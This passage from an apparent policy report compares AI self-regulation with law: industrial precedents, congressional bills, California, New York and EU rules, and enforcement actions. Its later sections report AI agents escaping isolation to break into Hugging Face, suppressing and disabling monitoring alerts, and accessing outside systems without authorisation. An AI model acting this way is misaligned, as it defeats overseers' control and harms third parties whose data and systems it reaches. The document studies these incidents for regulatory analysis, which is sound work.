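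A membership threshold based on computing power would spare a newcomer that uses little of it the costs of membership, even if its model was dangerous. Hassabis's threshold, based on what a model can do, would include that newcomer and impose those costs. Thomas leaves the threshold to the supervisor, because members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves, and relies on public comment to expose rules that keep competitors out. The supervisor could also scale fees to revenue, though a small company would still have to pay its own staff to prepare for the tests.

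### Constitutional limits on private power

US constitutional law restricts how much governing power Congress can give to a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an industry body's rules can't bind anyone without government approval. Some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to edit the rules. Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor would therefore approve every rule, hear appeals and keep its own power to enforce.

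These safeguards make the body easier to defend in court but leave it less independent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor may follow the White House's wishes. Thomas relies on the private board for independence, because the president couldn't remove its members. But a supervisor that can rewrite the board's rules can still overrule it. Thomas would limit these rewrites to the subjects listed in the statute, require reasons for them, and let courts settle disputes.

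FINRA's history suggests that government control can grow even when a private body regulates an industry. The Cato Institute describes how authority gradually moved from the private regulator to the SEC, partly through informal pressure. The regulator kept its staff and did much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly decided the rules.

People who distrust private regulators might welcome that shift. A year before the administration considered an AI version, a commentary in the Washington Examiner called such organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state", meaning that they used government power without being accountable for it. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions that criticism but argues that the model may suit AI because AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI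 agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents the abstract of a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. Frazier finds a serious case for delegating to private experts, because the government has limited expertise and slow procedures. An independent evaluator might also be more acceptable to other countries than the US government. But Frazier thinks advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers and the ways audited self-regulation has failed before.

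Fair procedures would answer some of the objections. *Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends transparent rules, due process protections and careful limits on the information members share. Thomas suggests that Congress could give people under investigation protections like those of the Fifth Amendment, which FINRA's targets lack today. A voluntary body would raise fewer constitutional problems because it would exercise no government power, but it couldn't make a developer join or follow its rules.

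## Self-regulation as a substitute for law

If AI companies regulated themselves well enough, Congress would have no need to regulate them. On the day of the White House Accord, a reporter asked President Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to do this. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). A better case for relying on self-regulation doesn't depend on anyone's character. It has four premises:

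1. Companies gain from being safe, because accidents cost them customers, staff and money.
2. Industry rules can change faster than statutes.
3. An early law would fix today's mistakes in place.
4. Existing law, above all liability for harm, deals with whatever is left.

### Testing the premises

Companies gain from safety, but usually less than the public does. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and removes a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth $500 million to society, but a company that would bear 40% of the damage saves only $200 million on average, so it leaves the safeguard out. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that failed self-regulation often harms a whole industry, which tempts each company to leave the work to others.

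A defender of self-regulation can reply that frontier AI has only a few large companies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that Du Pont was so large and had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it benefited from acting even if smaller firms did nothing. OpenAI or Google may be in a similar position. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and some AI disasters could cost far more than that.

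Companies can change their own rules faster than legislators can change a law, but that also lets them weaken the rules quickly. xAI dropped the capability thresholds from its draft framework within weeks of releasing a model that exceeded them. Defenders of self-regulation can fairly answer that some rules should be dropped, and that outsiders can object if companies publish their revisions. Publication helps only if outsiders know enough to tell whether a revision improves the rule or just suits the company. A statute can also leave technical details to people who can update them, so Congress doesn't have to vote again whenever a test becomes obsolete.

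Existing AI rules give some reason to fear that an early law would contain mistakes. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, support a statute, but they think the EU's AI Act and parts of the Biden administration's executive order used arbitrary thresholds based on computing power. But if Congress waits, it may write the law in a panic. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told reporters in September that if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Congress could instead pass an early law with an expiry date. Opponents can reply that legislatures often renew temporary laws without much thought, and that companies will have organised themselves around the old rules by then. Still, companies faced hasty government decisions in 2026 even without a statute, such as when the Commerce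 Department's letter took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

Liability covers harms that nobody thought to write a rule about. But courts act only after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. If a company worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners lose no more than if it had caused $200 billion. Self-regulation can even weaken liability. King and Lenox note that after an accident, a company could cite its membership of an industry programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent.

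Liability could be made stronger, perhaps with compulsory insurance. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said in September that he would introduce a bill on AI companies' liability. Stronger liability may well be a good idea, but it would require a new law, and the argument was that new laws were unnecessary.

### Regulating just enough to avoid a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves because it saves money. If pollution results from inefficient production, for example, a factory can reduce both together. Lyon considers this as one of the explanations for voluntary environmental programmes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. Companies may also restrain themselves because they expect a law if they don't.

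Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned the second explanation into an economic theory. Consumers who want a law have to organise, which takes time and money, so companies can offer enough voluntary restraint that consumers no longer find the campaign worthwhile. This resembles the way a company keeps rivals out of its market by making entry unprofitable, which economists had long studied, except that consumers stay out of politics because the restraint makes them better off.

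A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much restraint is enough. Suppose a law would be worth 100 points to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and succeed with probability *p*. If voluntary measures already give the public *V* points, a successful campaign adds only 100 − *V*. The public will campaign if

*p*(100 − *V*) > 30,

so the companies can prevent the campaign by offering *V* = 100 − 30/*p*.

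| Chance that a campaign succeeds | What the public expects from campaigning if companies offer nothing | Voluntary measures that prevent the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 75% | 45 | 60 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

If a campaign for a law has a 50% chance of success, the public can expect 20 points from campaigning but gets 40 from the companies' voluntary measures. The companies also gain if these measures cost them less than the expected cost of a law. A successful campaign, however, would have left the public with 70 points after campaign costs. Self-regulation can therefore be a better choice for the public than campaigning, even when a law would benefit it more.

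Companies offer less voluntarily as a law becomes less likely, and at a 30% chance of a law they need not offer anything. A government that promises never to legislate removes one of the main reasons for companies to regulate themselves.

The public can also lose if it misjudges the companies' measures. In the 50% case, if people believe the measures are worth 40 points when they are worth only 10, they give up a campaign that would have gained them another 15 on average. The measures also have to last after the campaign ends. A factory owner who has installed cleaner equipment has little reason to remove it, because the money is already spent. But an AI company can weaken its safety framework by publishing a new version, and people would have to organise again to stop it.

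Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. Membership is an imperfect measure, since people who join conservation groups may also press companies as customers or neighbours. But the result supports the idea that companies regulate themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater.

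*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examined agreements in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to companies that reach environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these agreements as a cheaper alternative to regulation. Lyon modelled them as potentially weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made a tax infeasible. Such an agreement doesn't prevent a better policy, because that policy could not have passed.

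### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Trade associations don't usually police their own members. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and observes that codes appear in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was in this position after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

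The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care. Its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, all had to adopt the programme. Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so by King and Lenox's reading a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

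Each company also sent the association an annual self-assessment signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member on those grounds.

King and Lenox used the programme to test two theories. Some scholars thought it could work without punishments because lagging companies would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, adopt new values and learn better methods. Others expected dirty companies to join for appearances (adverse selection) and members to do less than they had promised (moral hazard). King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies, allowing for differences in plant size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than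 non-members after the programme began.

Lenox and Nash compared self-regulation programmes in four industries in 2003 and found evidence of adverse selection, meaning that poor performers were more likely to join. In one programme, the threat of expulsion seemed to help keep them out.

The best later evidence is more mixed. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care membership from the kind of company that joined. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. But in a companion study, they estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 69%,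 or about three a year for every 100 plants.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while routine emissions drift over the neighbours. If so, the first premise of the substitution argument holds for only some harms. An AI developer would then guard its model carefully against theft but take less care to prevent harms that fall mostly on strangers.

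The chemical industry eventually strengthened Responsible Care, though the programme ran for more than a decade before it added third-party verification. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report's finding that King and Lenox's research had directly helped the programme improve. It also says that effective programmes usually have an outside threat and an impartial check on compliance.

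Under Responsible Care, as under the AI companies' frameworks, each company chooses its own targets, and the Accord asks for "robust" controls without defining them. An AI programme has far fewer members, so laggards should be easier to spot. But King and Lenox could measure the chemical companies' emissions only because a 1986 federal law made plants report their toxic releases to the government, which published the figures. AI has no comparable public record, so researchers might lack the data to tell whether an AI pledge had failed as Responsible Care did.

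### INPO and the regulator behind it

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and rate plants, and the chief executives of the other companies learn the ratings. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the standard study of the institute, takes its title from the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

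INPO could also turn to a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a point on which King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, which the NRC could then inspect for itself, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. This mattered because INPO's criticism alone did not always get problems fixed. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without result, and the NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

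Most accounts treat the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a success, and plants did run more reliably in the years after 1979. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every US nuclear operator joined, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules in the same period.

In frontier AI, as in nuclear power, one company's accident could hurt the few others in the industry. But electric utilities mostly served separate territories, so an operator lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing their best safety methods may reveal how they build their models. Unlike AI models, reactors also changed little between inspections. The biggest difference is that no AI regulator has the inspectors, technical records or clear legal power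 to shut an unsafe facility that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has. If the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), worked because the NRC backed it, its success is a reason to pass a law for AI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also come to depend too much on private checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that a new aircraft meets the rules. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX (32%) to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

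Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had given this software much more power late in the aircraft's development, and key FAA officials didn't know about the change.

A House committee's report on the crashes (2020) documented the pressures on Boeing, which was trying to catch up with a more efficient Airbus model. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the software as a minor feature. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

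Much of this would apply to an AI company that certified its own models for a government. Its engineers would understand the product best, it would face a close competitor, and the model might change after the main safety tests. In one respect Boeing's aircraft should have been easier to certify, because the FAA had decades of experience and detailed standards for aircraft, which AI lacks. A sceptic of regulation can reasonably point out that the FAA had full legal power to refuse the aircraft and approved it anyway. The public trusted an official certificate that rested largely on the manufacturer's own assurances. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who carry out checks on its behalf.

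### When companies keep promises to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when promises to self-regulate change behaviour, using data on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to facilities that found, reported and corrected their own violations, and facilities that accepted the offer committed to self-policing. Short and Toffel looked at which of these facilities improved their compliance.

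Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

One plausible way to reconcile the two findings about pressure is that regular inspection helps a willing company keep its promise, while a company that signs only to escape an imminent penalty loses interest once the threat has passed. The study can't fully rule out other explanations because facilities weren't randomly assigned to make the promise.

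For AI, the result suggests that a pledge will have the most effect on companies that were already fairly careful and the least on those that worry people most. The comparison favors the AI pledges, because every facility in the study was already subject to a law that defined a violation and provided for inspections, whereas signatories of the Accord have promised to police themselves mostly against their own standards.

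### The bill that failed on the day of the Accord

On 29 September 2026, before the White House released the text of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives the bill's name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

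The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible".

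According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" and was working on his own bill with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In Roll Call's account, he did not argue that the Accord had made a law unnecessary.

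Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, attacked the idea that self-regulation could replace law. He asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market flotations in history would regulate themselves instead of maximising the value of their shares.

### Did the Accord displace a law?

Congress was already stuck in mid-September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Senate negotiators had an ambitious draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted three other AI bills, none with a timetable for a vote.

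Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he called passing an AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the session after them. Hawley's older bill for compulsory testing had not passed either. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would have had the Energy Department test advanced models and would have fined companies at least $1 million a day for refusing. The page's latest entry for the bill is its referral to Cruz's committee on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord.

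The clearest evidence came a few hours before the White House meeting, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had reached a standstill and that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said they did not yet have bipartisan agreement.

The Accord therefore probably filled a gap that Congress would have left anyway, at least in the short run. If the chance of a federal law before the end of 2026 was 5% on the morning of 29 September, the Accord can't have reduced it by more than five percentage points. This fits Lyon's account of weak agreements better than the theory that companies make concessions to avert a serious threat of legislation. With so little chance of a law, the latter theory predicts that companies would offer almost nothing, which is what critics of the Accord think they did.

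The Accord may still have made Congress more comfortable delaying legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House meeting praising the industry's "statement of principles" and promising that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he didn't commit to writing any legislation. He might have said much the same without the Accord, but he would have had less to cite. The Accord could have a larger effect later if members of Congress treat the companies' promises as a reason to put off a bill that could otherwise pass.

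Even the administration soon wanted more than promises from AI companies. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. Officials had processed none of them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House was making AI companies disclose such incidents.

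The White House task force called reporting and fixing incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Within two weeks of praising self-regulation, the White House had announced a duty in mandatory terms, but no statute let a court enforce it.

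### Federal legislation since the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January. On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines for carrying out the Accord. The timing fits the theory that companies make firmer promises to forestall legislation when a law becomes more likely, but it is weak evidence because the task force had already set itself a 120-day timetable in October.

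The bills have also become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Senate negotiators' September draft, none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
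|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Rule before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval, in effect a licence | No binding federal safety standards |

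The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It covers even models that a company uses only internally, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

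These bills count against the idea that the Accord has reduced the demand for a law. If it had satisfied Congress, members would have been more likely to propose weaker bills or none. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and a president who opposes regulation could veto any that pass. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Trahan is still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, but he has not joined the new one.

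None of the three has become law. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it, developers would not have to follow most of its rules until the summer of 2028.

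## Laws that bind developers to their own safety plans

California and the European Union require AI companies to follow their own safety plans, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed such a requirement. All three laws have the developer write the plan, since it knows its models best, and hold it responsible for following the plan and reporting serious incidents. The laws differ most in how much the plan must contain and how large the penalties are for breaking it.

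### California's S.B. 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must report critical incidents and publish some basic facts when it releases the model. The main duties apply only to large developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

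A large developer must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

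The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for model weights, and risks from models used only inside the company. But the statute doesn't set thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by stating that in its framework.

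When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

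Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. With these protections, the OpenAI staff who took their worries about monitoring to executives could also have gone to the attorney general or federal authorities, if their jobs included managing these risks.

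Under S.B. 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $500 million of computing costs, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. An analysis for the California Assembly called S.B. 53 "very light-touch".

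### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of California's definitions, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

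The differences mostly make the law stricter. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also created a permanent office for the law within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules requiring companies to report or publish more information, so the state won't need a new statute each time it finds a gap. Large developers will share its running costs. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, and the office has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

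A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement is a little like licensing, but the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and the statute gives the office no power to reject it on the ground that a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of the fees it owes.

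### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's rules cover more models because their training compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the AI Act's safety duties apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

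The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks (severe risks that could spread widely), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts consulted companies and others to draft a separate Code of Practice that supplies the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

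Meta declined to sign, but it has the same legal duties under the Act as companies that did. It must show by other means that its measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information than a signatory. The Code is therefore voluntary in a much weaker sense than the White House Accord.

Signatories write their own safety frameworks, but the Code sets minimum requirements that California's law lacks. They must consider harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their security must at least protect models from insiders and from outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must also bring in independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release, compared with the two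 to three weeks that OpenAI's outside testers had with GPT-5.

Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

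| | California's S.B. 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, generally from 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must write | A safety framework covering ten subjects | The same, in more detail | Signatories write a framework and a report on each model; others show compliance in another way |
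| What they must disclose | The framework and test summaries to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | Similar, plus a registration statement | Mostly reports to the AI Office, with some public summaries |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general; the new office for registration | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
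| When it applies | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New models from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

For a large company, the maximum penalty is much smaller in California than in the EU. In the earlier example, a developer gained $200 million by breaking a promise and releasing a model six weeks early. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, it would need to be penalized for 200 violations at California's maximum to lose that gain. A company with $40 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $1.2 billion, so a 17% chance of paying the maximum would be enough to cancel the gain.

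The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also demand access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Neither American law lets an official block a release.

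### Anthropic's voluntary policy and its binding one

Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and a second policy written to satisfy S.B. 53. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the second, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, thirteen days before the law took effect. The framework sorts models into tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes the safeguards. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years.

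Anthropic used to publish system cards voluntarily. Since January, the law has required large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and a system card counts if it contains the required information. A large developer that released a model without those results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now be breaking the law.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
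|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic's view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it | Compliance with S.B. 53 and other regulations |
| If Anthropic breaks it | No penalty under S.B. 53 for the breach alone | Up to $1 million per violation |
| If Anthropic changes it | It follows its own procedure | It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |

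The voluntary policy still has some legal weight. S.B. 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could be breaking the law if it announced that it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it wasn't, even if it was following its compliance framework.

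Anthropic argued, accurately, that S.B. 53 stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but they can still abandon them openly. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause and published the new policy and its reasons. If that promise had been in the compliance framework, the law would have required only roughly the same disclosure.

### California's case against OpenAI

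The first big state lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety practices relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

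Both sides accept that OpenAI's experimental models got around the controls meant to isolate them and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI acknowledged this in August, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings, knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

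OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His answer is partly reasonable, but other companies' failures wouldn't make OpenAI's statements about its own safety true.

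Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but the orders could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

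S.B. 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and lawyers could disagree about whether hacking includes deceiving OpenAI's own monitors.

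A later discovery fits the definition better. OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The agents were not being tested, but the company would still have to judge whether they had used deception and how much they had raised the risk. The public might never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law keeps such reports confidential.

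Private plaintiffs have fewer legal grounds to sue. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), from a website that tracks AI agent incidents, mentioned a Hugging Face lawsuit in October, a month before California sued. But New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue, and only California's attorney general can recover penalties under S.B. 53. A class action therefore has to rely on other law, such as negligence or consumer protection, and its members may have to show that they were harmed. That is difficult if an escaped agent put millions of people at risk but took data from only a few.

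### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU's AI Office has written to OpenAI and Anthropic with requests about the Hugging Face attack and a recent Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises, first reported the requests on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

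The AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. By 6 December it had their replies and was assessing them, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month. Neither a request for information nor the opening of an investigation is a finding that a company broke the law.

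Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. An explanatory passage in the Act applies this exclusion to "product-oriented" testing as well as pure science (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI says that a research model used only internally was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, so the companies have a strong textual argument that the Act does not apply.

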